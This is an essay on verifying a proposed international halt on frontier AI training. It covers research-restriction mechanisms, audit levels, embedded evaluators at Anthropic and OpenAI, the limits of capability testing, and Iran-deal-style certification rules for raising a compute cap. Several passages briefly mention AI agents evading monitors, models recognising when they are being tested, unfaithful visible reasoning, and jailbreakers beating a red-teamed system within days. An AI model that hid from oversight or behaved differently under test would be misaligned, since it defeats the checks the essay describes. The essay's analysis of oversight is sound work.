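*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms governments could use to check the limits on research that would accompany the draft treaty's compute cap. These limits would be hard to verify because algorithmic research can take little compute. A study cited in the paper found that developers had made about half of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, and eight is half of what the draft treaty would let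 anyone keep unmonitored.

Scher's methods for declared laboratories resemble the supervision of other hazardous industries. Resident auditors could work full-time inside a company, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers could register their plans in advance and submit results before publication. The company could keep records of its meetings, code and computing jobs for inspectors to request. Other industries already use most of these measures, but each measure covers only the people and work that the company has declared.

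Software could read far more than human auditors can. Scher suggests that an AI system screen all of a laboratory's code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to make sure that the laboratory submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the reviewing system. Scher also proposes checking every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could still invent a new algorithm, but these checks would make it hard to use on the largest clusters.

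To find secret projects, he puts whistleblowers first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer informants rewards, and asylum for their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers in a neutral place or search buildings at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand such a search anywhere in another member state, but no member has ever used this right.

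All of this depends on insiders who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the true reason for the dismissals, an agreement that relied on insiders would have to protect them from their employers.

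Whistleblowers will also matter less if AI systems take over most AI research, as several companies intend. A secret project could then consist of a few people and a room of chips. Scher therefore regards undeclared data centres as the hardest problem. He expects that criminalising the research would by itself cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could use the same surveillance powers against legitimate researchers and political opponents.

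A verifier could use similar access to certify a company's safety controls, for example that it protects its models from theft, that its monitoring system covers every agent, or that its staff can shut a model down. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort such audits into four levels. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to confidential information and examines the company as a whole. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

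Auditors at the second level could have tested each repair OpenAI said it had made after the review by METR and Redwood Research, and reported the result before training resumed. That would have been a narrow certificate, like one line of the IAEA's checklist.

Unlike concrete in a reactor vessel, a software control can be removed by changing one setting. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Confirming that a monitor is running also does not show that it would catch a determined and very capable AI agent. Testing that requires attacking the system, and the result depends on the attackers' skill.

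### Judging whether a more capable system would be safe

Companies and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. According to Scher and Thiergart, a rival government could rely on the results only if the evaluator has the same model that the company uses, neither side can steal the other's secrets, and the tests measure what they are meant to measure.

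Proving that the model in use is the one that was tested is largely an engineering problem. A secure chip can turn the model and its code into a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters either. An inspector can compare the fingerprint from the test with the one from the model in use. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's secure mode for the H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and they doubted that it would withstand an attack by a state. Developers also often changed a model between the outside test and its release, so for the fingerprints to match, they would have to stop doing this or submit the final version for testing.

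They expected the science of testing to take much longer. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. By then, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours.

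When a model completes the hardest tasks available, the evaluator learns only the minimum the model can do. To certify safety, an evaluator would need to know the maximum, which Scher notes nobody can currently establish. A model may also do better once someone prompts it better or gives it better tools. Models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested, which further weakens the evidence. Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this helps only as long as the text is readable and reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

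A certificate for raising a compute cap would also have to cover systems that nobody had trained yet, and Scher points out that researchers have no strong basis for predicting how more computation or better data will change a model's abilities. He would therefore use tests during a halt to detect improvements that the agreement was supposed to prevent, so that inspectors would know to investigate.

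Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. A model that breaks into a secure network during a test has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator prompted it badly, used weak tools or stopped too soon. The IAEA has the same problem when it looks for hidden nuclear material, but its inspectors know what a bomb requires, and there is no comparable list of what a dangerous AI system requires.

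Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessors publish. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that outside evaluations relied almost entirely on trusting developers not to deceive the evaluators.

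One proposal is that two rival governments might one day jointly build an AI that both trust to examine a model and report only the result, so that the model's details stay secret. But the governments would first need to know that the testing AI was itself competent and honest, which is the same kind of question they would be asking it to answer about the model.

### Who could issue the certificate?

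In late 2026, the outside evaluators with the deepest access worked by invitation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's.

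The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing its findings. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that carries out narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission.

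Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, but "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR's access also depends on a voluntary arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

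Funding is a second weakness. Anthropic's announcement said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilot projects with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would make the nonprofits more independent of the company, but they would need donors able to support work inside one of the richest industries in the world.

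OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, among them METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that they were given less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it gives auditors no right of entry.

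Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would make private auditors more credible. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as a board does for American accounting firms. Legislators could make audits compulsory. A state law such as Illinois's on AI audits can create duties that a voluntary accord cannot, but it would have no force against a laboratory in China or a secret military project.

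National institutes are publicly funded, so they do not depend on AI companies for income. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023 inside a government department, without legal power to demand access to models. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the Commerce Department and also began by relying on voluntary cooperation. Either could become a strong national regulator if legislators gave it powers. But national institutes would have difficulty verifying an international halt, because the US and China would each have little reason to accept a report from an arm of the other's government.

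That leaves a new international body, whose powers would come from a treaty. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, its inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and its member states' intelligence agencies would help it find undeclared ones. It would have far stronger powers than METR has at Anthropic. But it would be exposed to political pressure, since the United States and China would control its leadership and member governments would presumably fund it. The draft also protects each country's right to gather its own evidence, so no country would have to rely only on the body's findings. Scher suggests that an international judge, whose appointment the host country has accepted, issue warrants for searches, so that a government couldn't protect its own companies and foreign inspectors couldn't search wherever they liked.

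## How far does the Iran model carry over to ending an AI halt?

Even if governments created an inspectorate they all trusted, they would still have to agree on what happens when it reports that the conditions for relaxing the halt are met. In the Iran deal, the inspectors' report ended the UN sanctions on the day it arrived, and an AI treaty could likewise let a report raise a compute cap. Most of the legal technique would work as well for chips as it did for centrifuges. But permission to train a more powerful AI system is riskier to grant than sanctions relief, mainly because nobody can take it back once a developer has used it.

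### The no-precedent clause

The negotiators did not want the Iran deal treated as a model. In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the UN Security Council decided that the deal's provisions applied only between Iran and the powers it had negotiated with, and "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other State". Paragraph 24 keeps this clause in force even if the old sanctions return. Western governments hold that the sanctions did return in September 2025, so on their account the clause still applies. Russia, China and Iran hold that it lapsed on 18 October with the rest of the resolution.

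Either way, the clause is a small obstacle. It keeps a government from claiming Iran's treatment as a right, or from demanding that another country accept Iran's limits because Iran did. An AI treaty would bind its members because they had signed it, and they could copy any procedure they liked from the Iran deal.

Some experts wanted to copy the deal from the start. Perkovich (2016), in *The Iran Deal's Building Blocks of a Better Nuclear Order*, argued that other countries with nuclear programmes could adopt its enrichment limits and inspection rules, and that the Security Council could reuse snapback. Russia and others had insisted that the deal set no precedent, and he expected that changing their minds would take years of bargaining. He also warned that if the deal collapsed, the resulting crisis would overwhelm any attempt to spread its provisions. It did collapse, so anyone who proposes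 it as a model for AI has to separate the parts that worked from the parts that failed.

*From the Iran Nuclear Deal to a Middle East Zone?* (Zak and Sabet, 2021), a collection of essays for the UN's disarmament research institute, examines how far the Iran deal could serve as a model for a proposed treaty banning weapons of mass destruction from the whole Middle East. That treaty would bind 24 states to identical obligations, which makes it more like an AI halt among rivals than the Iran deal was. One contributor, Andreas Persbo, warns that "hard cases make bad law", meaning that rules tailored to one difficult country may not suit others.

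### What carries over

The list of conditions is the easiest part to copy. Because the Iran negotiators fixed eleven items in July 2015, nobody could add a twelfth in January 2016. The parties to an AI halt could also write down in advance which chips inspectors must have counted and which monitoring systems they must have seen working. Dina Esfandiary, in the collection by Zak and Sabet, credits the Iran talks' narrow agenda for much of their progress. She also thinks the small number of participants had a drawback, since American allies in the region had no part in the talks and later pressed Washington to leave the deal. An AI treaty between a few leading countries would run the same risk.

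A list of conditions for AI would also go out of date. Iran's list had to last only six months, and the physics of enrichment does not change. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a list written in the first year of a halt would no longer fit the technology by the fifth. The parties would have to revise it on a schedule, and each revision would reopen the bargaining the list was supposed to settle.

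They could also prepare the law in advance. Each country would enforce the cap through its own legislation, so when it joined, it could pass an amendment that would raise the legal limit on the date of the certificate, much as the EU did for its sanctions in October 2015. An AI agreement would have an advantage over the Iran deal, because a government that refused to raise its domestic cap would hold back only its own developers, whereas a government that kept its sanctions on Iran harmed Iran. But a government that controlled the supply of chips, or of the machines that make them, could still hold back other countries by refusing to export. Iran's experience with banks showed that legal permission may be worth little in practice, so the advance legislation would have to cover export controls too.

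A verifier that is not a party to the deal is harder to reproduce. The IAEA gained nothing from the sanctions relief, had no seat on the Joint Commission and had inspected nuclear sites for half a century. Grégoire Mallard and Farzan Sabet, writing in the same collection, want to go further than the Iran deal and have technical organisations decide whether a state has broken the rules, because states are more likely to accept their decisions as objective.

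The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues takes the opposite approach. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing the United States and China, and either side could refuse. Two countries that fear each other's AI might well insist on this, since each would have evidence from its own people. But an inspector who answers to a rival government can refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. If the same inspectors had to certify the end of the halt, certification would in effect be another vote by the two governments.

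A treaty can easily make relief take effect automatically on certification, but the consequences would follow much faster for AI. UN sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, and Boeing signed its first contract eleven months later, so governments would have had little to undo if the IAEA had discovered a mistake in February. AI developers who already had the chips could start a larger training run on the evening of the certificate and finish it within days. An AI treaty, unlike the Iran deal, would therefore need a waiting period between certification and the end of the halt.

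### What does not carry over

The 2016 certificate removed penalties but left the limits on enrichment in place. Scher and colleagues' draft uses certification in a similar way. Any attack on a forbidden project must stop once the coalition certifies that the work has ceased, but the cap on training stays. The draft provides no certificate for raising the cap itself. The Iran deal offers no example of one either, because the negotiators gave the enrichment limits end dates, so no inspector's report lifted them.

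A certificate that ended an AI halt would need stronger evidence than one under the Iran deal, since no second limit would remain if the verifier was wrong. The parties could keep some protection by raising the cap in steps and leaving the inspectors in place, so that each certificate permitted only a somewhat larger training run.

The second difference is that only Iran had to satisfy the inspectors. Its compliance did not bring the other participants closer to a bomb or put them behind in a race for one. In an AI halt, every major party would be restricted while competing with the others, and a higher cap would help whoever has the most chips. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With such a gap, each government would ask whether a higher cap was safe and who gained from it.

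The cap would have to rise for every country at once. If countries were certified one at a time, as Iran was, the first to pass could train while its rivals waited, which is what they joined the halt to prevent. The least cooperative party would therefore determine when the cap rose.

Rivals of equal standing would also be harder to bring into such an agreement. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser on non-proliferation, argues in the collection by Zak and Sabet that states in a Middle Eastern zone would accept limits mainly so that their neighbours had to accept them too. Heavy sanctions pushed Iran to accept limits, and he sees no comparable pressure on a group of equals. Nobody could sanction both the United States and China the way the world sanctioned Iran.

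Snapback was similarly one-sided. Any participant state could use it against Iran, but Iran had no equivalent when the United States reimposed its sanctions. Iran responded by exceeding the deal's limits. Mallard and Sabet call this gap the deal's "Achilles heel". They expect other states to be more reluctant to accept such a mechanism after seeing what happened to Iran. An AI version would have to work against every member, including the most powerful.

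The third difference is that governments could withdraw Iran's sanctions relief. When Washington reimposed its sanctions, Iran's oil exports fell by roughly four fifths in about a year. Iran kept the money it had already earned, but the sanctions could work without anyone recovering it. A trained model, by contrast, is a set of files, and a copy of even a very large one fits on a few portable drives. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can keep a copy. Restoring the old cap would prevent the next model but leave the existing one in use.

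For this reason Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would take more intrusive monitoring. To allow time to correct a mistake, a treaty could require developers to keep any model trained above the old cap inside a monitored facility for some months. If the certificate turned out to be wrong, inspectors could have the model deleted, but it would be very difficult to prove that nobody had copied it.

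The contrast with Iran is only partial. What Iranian engineers learned from running advanced centrifuges after 2019 is just as permanent, and reimposing sanctions can't erase it.

### An illustration with five parties

The certificate's power depends on the rule that connects it to the cap. In a hypothetical example, five countries, A to E, have capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and agreed that the cap will rise to 10²⁵ FLOP after an independent verifier certifies that a published list of conditions has been met. The verifier issues the certificate, and only E objects. E may sincerely think the list was too weak, or it may be behind and want time to catch up, but the rules treat both cases alike.

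A has 100,000 H100 chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take them 28 hours at full speed, or about three days in practice. E has 5,000 chips and would need about two months.

If raising the cap requires a unanimous vote, E votes no and the cap stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, so the certificate is only advisory. If the certificate automatically raises the cap, E can protest but cannot delay the increase, and A may have its new model by the end of the week.

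The parties might instead let the cap rise after 30 days unless a majority objects. E would need two of the other four to join it. None does, so the cap rises a month after the certificate. Resolution 2231 contains a similar rule. When the Joint Commission recommended approving a nuclear sale to Iran, the approval took effect unless the Security Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. A permanent member that favoured the sale could veto the rejection.

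The last rule is automatic lifting with snapback. The cap rises the day the certificate is issued, but any country may complain, and 30 days after a complaint the old cap returns unless all five vote to keep the new one. E complains on the first day and votes no, so the old cap returns a month later. By then A has had time for about ten runs and E for half of one. E is then further behind than before and can no longer legally finish its own model.

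A could also exploit this rule. It could train a model in the first three days, complain on the fourth, and have the old cap back in place before E was ready. Nobody could have gained this way from snapback in the Iran deal. The parties could close the loophole by having any complaint immediately suspend all new runs for the 30 days they took to decide. But then every country could stop its rivals' training for a month whenever it liked.

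Suppose another country, D, shuts the inspectors out of its data centres, either before the verifier has finished its work or after the cap has risen.

| Rule for raising the cap | E objects, inspectors have access | D shuts inspectors out before the certificate | D shuts inspectors out after the cap has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous vote | Stays at 10²⁴ | Stays at 10²⁴, since E still votes no | Stays at 10²⁵ if lowering it also takes a unanimous vote |
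| Automatic on the certificate | Rises the same day | Stays at 10²⁴, since there is no certificate | Stays at 10²⁵ |
| Automatic unless a majority objects within 30 days | Rises after 30 days | Stays at 10²⁴, since the 30 days never begin | Stays at 10²⁵ |
| Automatic, with snapback | Rises the same day, falls back 30 days after E complains | Stays at 10²⁴, since there is no certificate | Falls back 30 days after any complaint, but nobody can check D |

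If D shuts out inspectors before the certificate is issued, the cap stays where it is under all four rules. The automatic rules remove E's veto, but they let any country keep the cap in place by refusing inspections. D's obstruction would be an open breach, for which the others could penalise it, whereas E's vote would be lawful. But penalties may not be enough. Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites since June 2025 despite heavy sanctions.

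If D acts after the cap has risen, only snapback can lower it, because snapback is triggered by a complaint and does not need a finding by the verifier. The other four would then be obeying the lower cap without knowing whether D was. They could avoid relying on a complaint by having the certificate expire every few months unless the verifier renewed it, but then D could lower the cap for all five on its own. Withdrawing permission only from D would be fairer, though a country that nobody can observe may be the one training the largest models.

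### Objections to certified lifting

Companies and governments would press the verifier hard for a certificate that opened the way to more powerful AI, since it could be worth a great deal to them. In Iran's case, governments mostly worked around the inspectors, as when the IAEA's board closed the file on past weapons work despite Amano's frank report. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governments on the Executive Council could put more direct pressure on the technical body, since they would fund it and could dismiss its head.

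The parties could address this by setting the budget years ahead and giving the head a single term with no threat of dismissal. The draft also contains a good safeguard. It requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so either country could expose a certificate that the evidence didn't support. The smaller members would have no such check. The safeguard would also work less well for judgements than for counts, because two intelligence services could check a figure for chips, but an overly optimistic verdict on safety would look much like an honest one.

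The conditions might also be met in letter only, as when the Joint Commission stopped counting some uranium waste towards Iran's limit. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into satisfying a condition whatever its purpose. He describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers. They often succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Under a treaty that required a system to survive 3,000 hours of such testing, this system would have been correctly certified, giving a false sense of security.

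The verifier could keep part of each test secret, repeat the tests after the cap rises, and let the public attack the system before certifying it. The parties could also raise the cap in small steps, so that a company gains less by passing a weak test. Each of these measures would help a little. It would help more to let the verifier refuse a certificate when a company meets a condition's wording but not its purpose, though this would give the verifier the discretion that a written list was meant to remove.

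A third objection is that a country may leave despite a clean report, as the United States did in 2018. No certificate can prevent this. When the United States left, it withdrew sanctions relief that no other participant could replace. A country that left an AI halt would be free to train AI models, but the others could respond by doing the same.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, ended for every member once any one of them gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936. Under such a clause, no country stays bound after a rival leaves, and a government considering leaving knows it won't get a head start. Two years' notice suited battleships, which usually took longer than that to build, but a large AI training run takes days. Notice would therefore protect the other countries only if inspectors stayed at the departing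 country's sites until the notice period ended.

How much that matters depends on how close the rivals are. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a country that kept to the halt after its main rival left would soon regret staying in.

The most dangerous objection is that governments may disagree about whether a reversal has taken effect. After the American attempt at snapback in 2020, Mallard and Sabet wrote, there were "two parallel universes", one in which UN sanctions had returned and one in which they had not. The same thing happened in 2025. Governments can live with such a disagreement about an arms embargo for years. But if they disagreed about a compute cap, A would believe that its 10²⁵ FLOP training run was lawful while E believed it was forbidden. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues,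 E might then consider itself entitled to attack A's data centres.

Better drafting would remove some of the causes. The Iran deal left open what a country loses when it leaves and whether it must finish the dispute procedure before it complains. An AI treaty could settle both points in a few sentences. It would also need someone to rule quickly on the remaining disputes. The Iran deal allowed 35 days for its procedure, a limit the participants could extend by consensus. Iran and the three European governments each started the procedure in 2020, and according to Zak and Sabet's collection, neither attempt produced a result.

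Scher and colleagues propose a procedure that is much faster on paper. An accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. But the Executive Council would rule by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Either could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Since these two countries are the most likely opponents in a dispute, the faster procedure would not help much.

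The lower cap could apply during a dispute, since a wrongly delayed training run can take place later but a completed one cannot be undone. This would reward countries that complain for tactical reasons, though smaller remedies would make such complaints less damaging. Mallard and Sabet point out that snapback was so drastic that lesser Iranian breaches were likely to go unanswered, and they recommend graduated responses. In the AI draft, the technical body could order a pause in a single training run that showed worrying behaviour, without affecting anyone else's.

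### The alternatives

A fixed end date does not need a verifier. In the example, the cap would rise on the agreed date whatever E thought and whether or not D admitted inspectors. End dates made the Iran deal easier for Tehran to accept, and they might attract governments that fear an endless AI halt, which is one advantage of Finke's five-year proposal. Einhorn would still leave end dates out of a treaty among equals, because the value of such a treaty lies in knowing that the neighbours remain bound. An end date suits a halt meant to gain a known amount of time, for instance to build an inspectorate, but not one that is waiting for a scientific result, which nobody can schedule.

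In a vote, governments could consider anything they thought relevant, including intelligence reports and unemployment, and they would answer for the decision themselves. The disadvantage is that by the time of the vote, each party knows who has the most chips and who would gain from a higher cap. A government unhappy with that can demand concessions on trade or Taiwan in return for its vote. Replacing unanimity with majority voting would remove E's veto, but it could also let three smaller countries outvote A, which might then leave. With a certificate, the parties bargain at the start, when they know less about who will benefit.

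An expert council would judge whether a more capable system is safe to train, which inspectors can't do. The closest equivalent in the Iran deal was a three-person advisory board that could give nonbinding opinions on disputes. The negotiators hardly discussed who would sit on it, but the choice of members would largely determine what an AI council decided. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on the main risks and the best remedies, and he expects that a survey now would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. Governments would therefore fight over every seat, and a balanced council would probably be unable to agree.

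Agreement may grow as the evidence improves, which would make a council more useful. Its approval could even be one item on the verifier's list. The verifier could easily confirm that the council had voted yes, but the certificate would be no more reliable about safety than the council itself.
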